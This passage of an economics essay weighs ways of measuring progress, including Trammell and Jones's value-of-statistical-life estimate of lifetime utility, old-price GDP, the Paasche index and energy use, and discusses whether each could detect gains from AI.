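| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3% a year multiplies lifetime utility by 6.9 over the whole period, while the income-based series gives a factor of 5.1. The final paper, from June 2026, keeps this range. Pethokoukis quotes the paper as calling the calculation "just suggestive".

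That caution is necessary because small errors compound over 84 years. Changing the interest rate by one percentage point changes the final multiple by a factor of about 2.3. The slides show the effect on the income-based series.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill yield | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
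| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

The abstract of the final paper repeats the last result, that lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half at a rate 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill yield. Economists have no agreed way to choose the rate. Stocks have historically returned several percentage points more than Treasury bills, and standard models of saving cannot explain why investors demand so much extra for the risk. The slides include the caveat that a full treatment of risk can make utility growth negative.

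### How much to believe

In the wage-based figures, lifetime utility rises 8.7-fold by 1980 and then falls by a fifth during the decades when personal computers, the internet and smartphones arrived. Changing the rate of time preference or adding a constant to the interest rate would not remove this slowdown, because either change would shift growth equally in both periods.

Poor data may explain it. Costa and Kahn's estimates cover men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education, while the Department of Transportation uses a single figure for everyone, derived by other methods. In the earlier essay, Trammell doubted that combining the two could reveal much. The income-based series doesn't combine them, and it shows lifetime utility falling between 1980 and 2000 but ending 21% above its 1980 level. Some of the fall may be spurious. Interest rates were very high in the early 1980s,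 and if savers expected more inflation than they got, the value of a dollar fell more slowly than those rates imply, so the formula understates growth.

But the income-based series has a worse problem. If the VSL rises in proportion to income by assumption, the formula becomes

growth of W = growth of nominal income + ρ − i

With nominal income per person growing by about 5.6% a year, this is 5.6 + 1 − 4.7, or 1.9% a year, which compounds to about a fivefold increase. The result depends entirely on how income growth compared with interest rates, and uses no evidence about what people would pay to stay alive. A new medicine that made life much better without changing incomes or interest rates would not change it. Only independent estimates of the VSL can test whether new goods raised utility by more than the conventional method implies.

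Researchers also disagree about how much the VSL rises with income. Costa and Kahn's estimates imply that it rises by more than 1% when income rises by 1%, while other researchers have found only 0.5% or 0.6%. The slides use 0.7% and 1.3%, which give a 1.3-fold and a 21-fold rise in lifetime utility. This range is too wide, because the figures imply that Trammell and Jones applied the percentages to income in current dollars, which counts inflation as real income growth. With real income growing by 2% a year, the range would be roughly threefold to eightfold.

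Estimates of the level of the VSL are no more settled. *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* (Payson, Dwyer and Payson, 2026) argues that taking the median of widely divergent studies creates an illusion of consensus. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates the VSL for all 189 countries with World Bank income data, with averages of $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. To the extent that such figures are calculated from income, using them to measure progress would be as circular as using the income-based American series.

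The case for large gains is strongest between 1940 and 1980. Trammell checked whether the Second World War had distorted the starting point, and found that lifetime utility still more than tripled from 1950 to 1980, even without discounting the future. With an unrealistically high interest rate of about 7% a year throughout, lifetime utility rose by 61% between 1940 and 1980, still more than the 46% given by the conventional method.

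Even if the figure were correct, life might not have improved. The formula measures how much better people think life is than death, so the gap would also widen if death became more frightening. People may have stopped believing in heaven, or come to feel a stronger duty to stay alive for others. They may also have become better informed about risk. If miners once underestimated the dangers of coal mining, they would have demanded higher pay once they learned of them, even though they valued their lives no more than before. Trammell treats the result as modest evidence for each of these explanations as well as for faster growth in utility.

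Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI missing from GDP may appear in the value of a statistical life (VSL). Their method would be better at detecting a change in the pace of progress than at measuring the pace itself, because a constant error in the interest rate or time preference cancels out when we compare two periods. Researchers would still need VSL estimates produced by the same method year after year, and the United States lacks such a series after 1980.

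### Output at old prices

Wentworth thought that valuing future output at today's prices might give an idea of how strange the future will look, but did not propose this as a measure of welfare. When commenters on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* suggested measuring total consumer surplus instead, Wentworth replied that economists chose such measures for judging policies, and that they are not necessarily useful for predicting the course of AI.

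*Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (johnswentworth, 2024) notes that American output, measured at 1984 prices, has grown by several orders of magnitude, with almost all of the growth coming from electronics.

Trammell replied with a hypothetical in which, next year, someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply and someone else builds a car that runs on it. If caviar was 0.01% of spending and its output rises 100,000-fold, GDP at the old prices rises elevenfold, yet the roads would look much as they do now. In the 2026 essay, Trammell adds that turning the oceans into orange juice would create a weird world of free orange juice, but not an economic explosion.

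Jess Riedel made the same objection using transistors. At the 1949 price of about $1,000 each, the transistors now made in a year would be worth more than 30 billion times US GDP.

These examples show that old-price GDP fails even as a measure of strangeness. Its growth depends mainly on whichever good's output has grown most, whether that good has changed daily life or only replaced petrol. It also requires old prices for goods that did not exist then, so a statistician's guess at those prices could determine the measured growth. A forecaster would learn more from a list of the goods whose output had grown fastest.

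Trammell tentatively proposes ordinary chained GDP as a measure of how fast the world feels as if it is changing. Real GDP growth might track this feeling if people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. Path dependence would then be less of a problem, because passing through a strange intermediate state can make the overall change feel more dramatic. But spending is a poor guide to attention when people use free services for hours each day.

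### Today's basket and energy use

Riedel also considered measuring the future economy by how many times it could buy today's output. This measure is nominal GDP at a future date divided by the cost of this year's output at that date's prices, which is the Paasche index.

If half of today's spending goes to food and half to concerts, and food becomes free while concert prices stay the same, the basket costs half as much as before. With total spending unchanged, the measure only doubles, however abundant food becomes. Riedel rejected the measure because the items whose costs fall most slowly eventually make up nearly all of the basket's cost. Households could still use it to learn whether they can afford their present way of life. But as producers discontinue today's goods, statisticians would have to estimate more and more of the prices.

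Energy use can be measured without prices. A joule is the same in 1960 and 2060, so there are no weights to choose, and the total does not depend on the path the economy took to reach it. Trammell recommends energy use specifically for measuring how quickly people use up the "cosmic endowment", the resources of the universe that they could eventually reach.

Energy use is a poor measure of living standards. A household that replaces filament bulbs with LEDs gets the same light from much less energy, and a badly insulated house uses more energy than a well-insulated one without being warmer. A data centre's electricity consumption likewise does not show whether it is being used for medical research or to generate spam.

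Energy use could still reveal a physical expansion that GDP growth missed. If robots were building more robots while people spent most of their money on a few scarce goods, real GDP might grow slowly even as energy use rose rapidly. Energy use that grew by 30% a year would multiply 5,000-fold in about 33 years. Riedel thought that people who care about such changes for their own sake should measure them directly, by tracking energy use or counting colonised planets. Riedel also thought that slow GDP growth in such a world would mean that whoever controlled the economy had unusual wants, since a vast increase in physical power would be giving them little more of what they valued.
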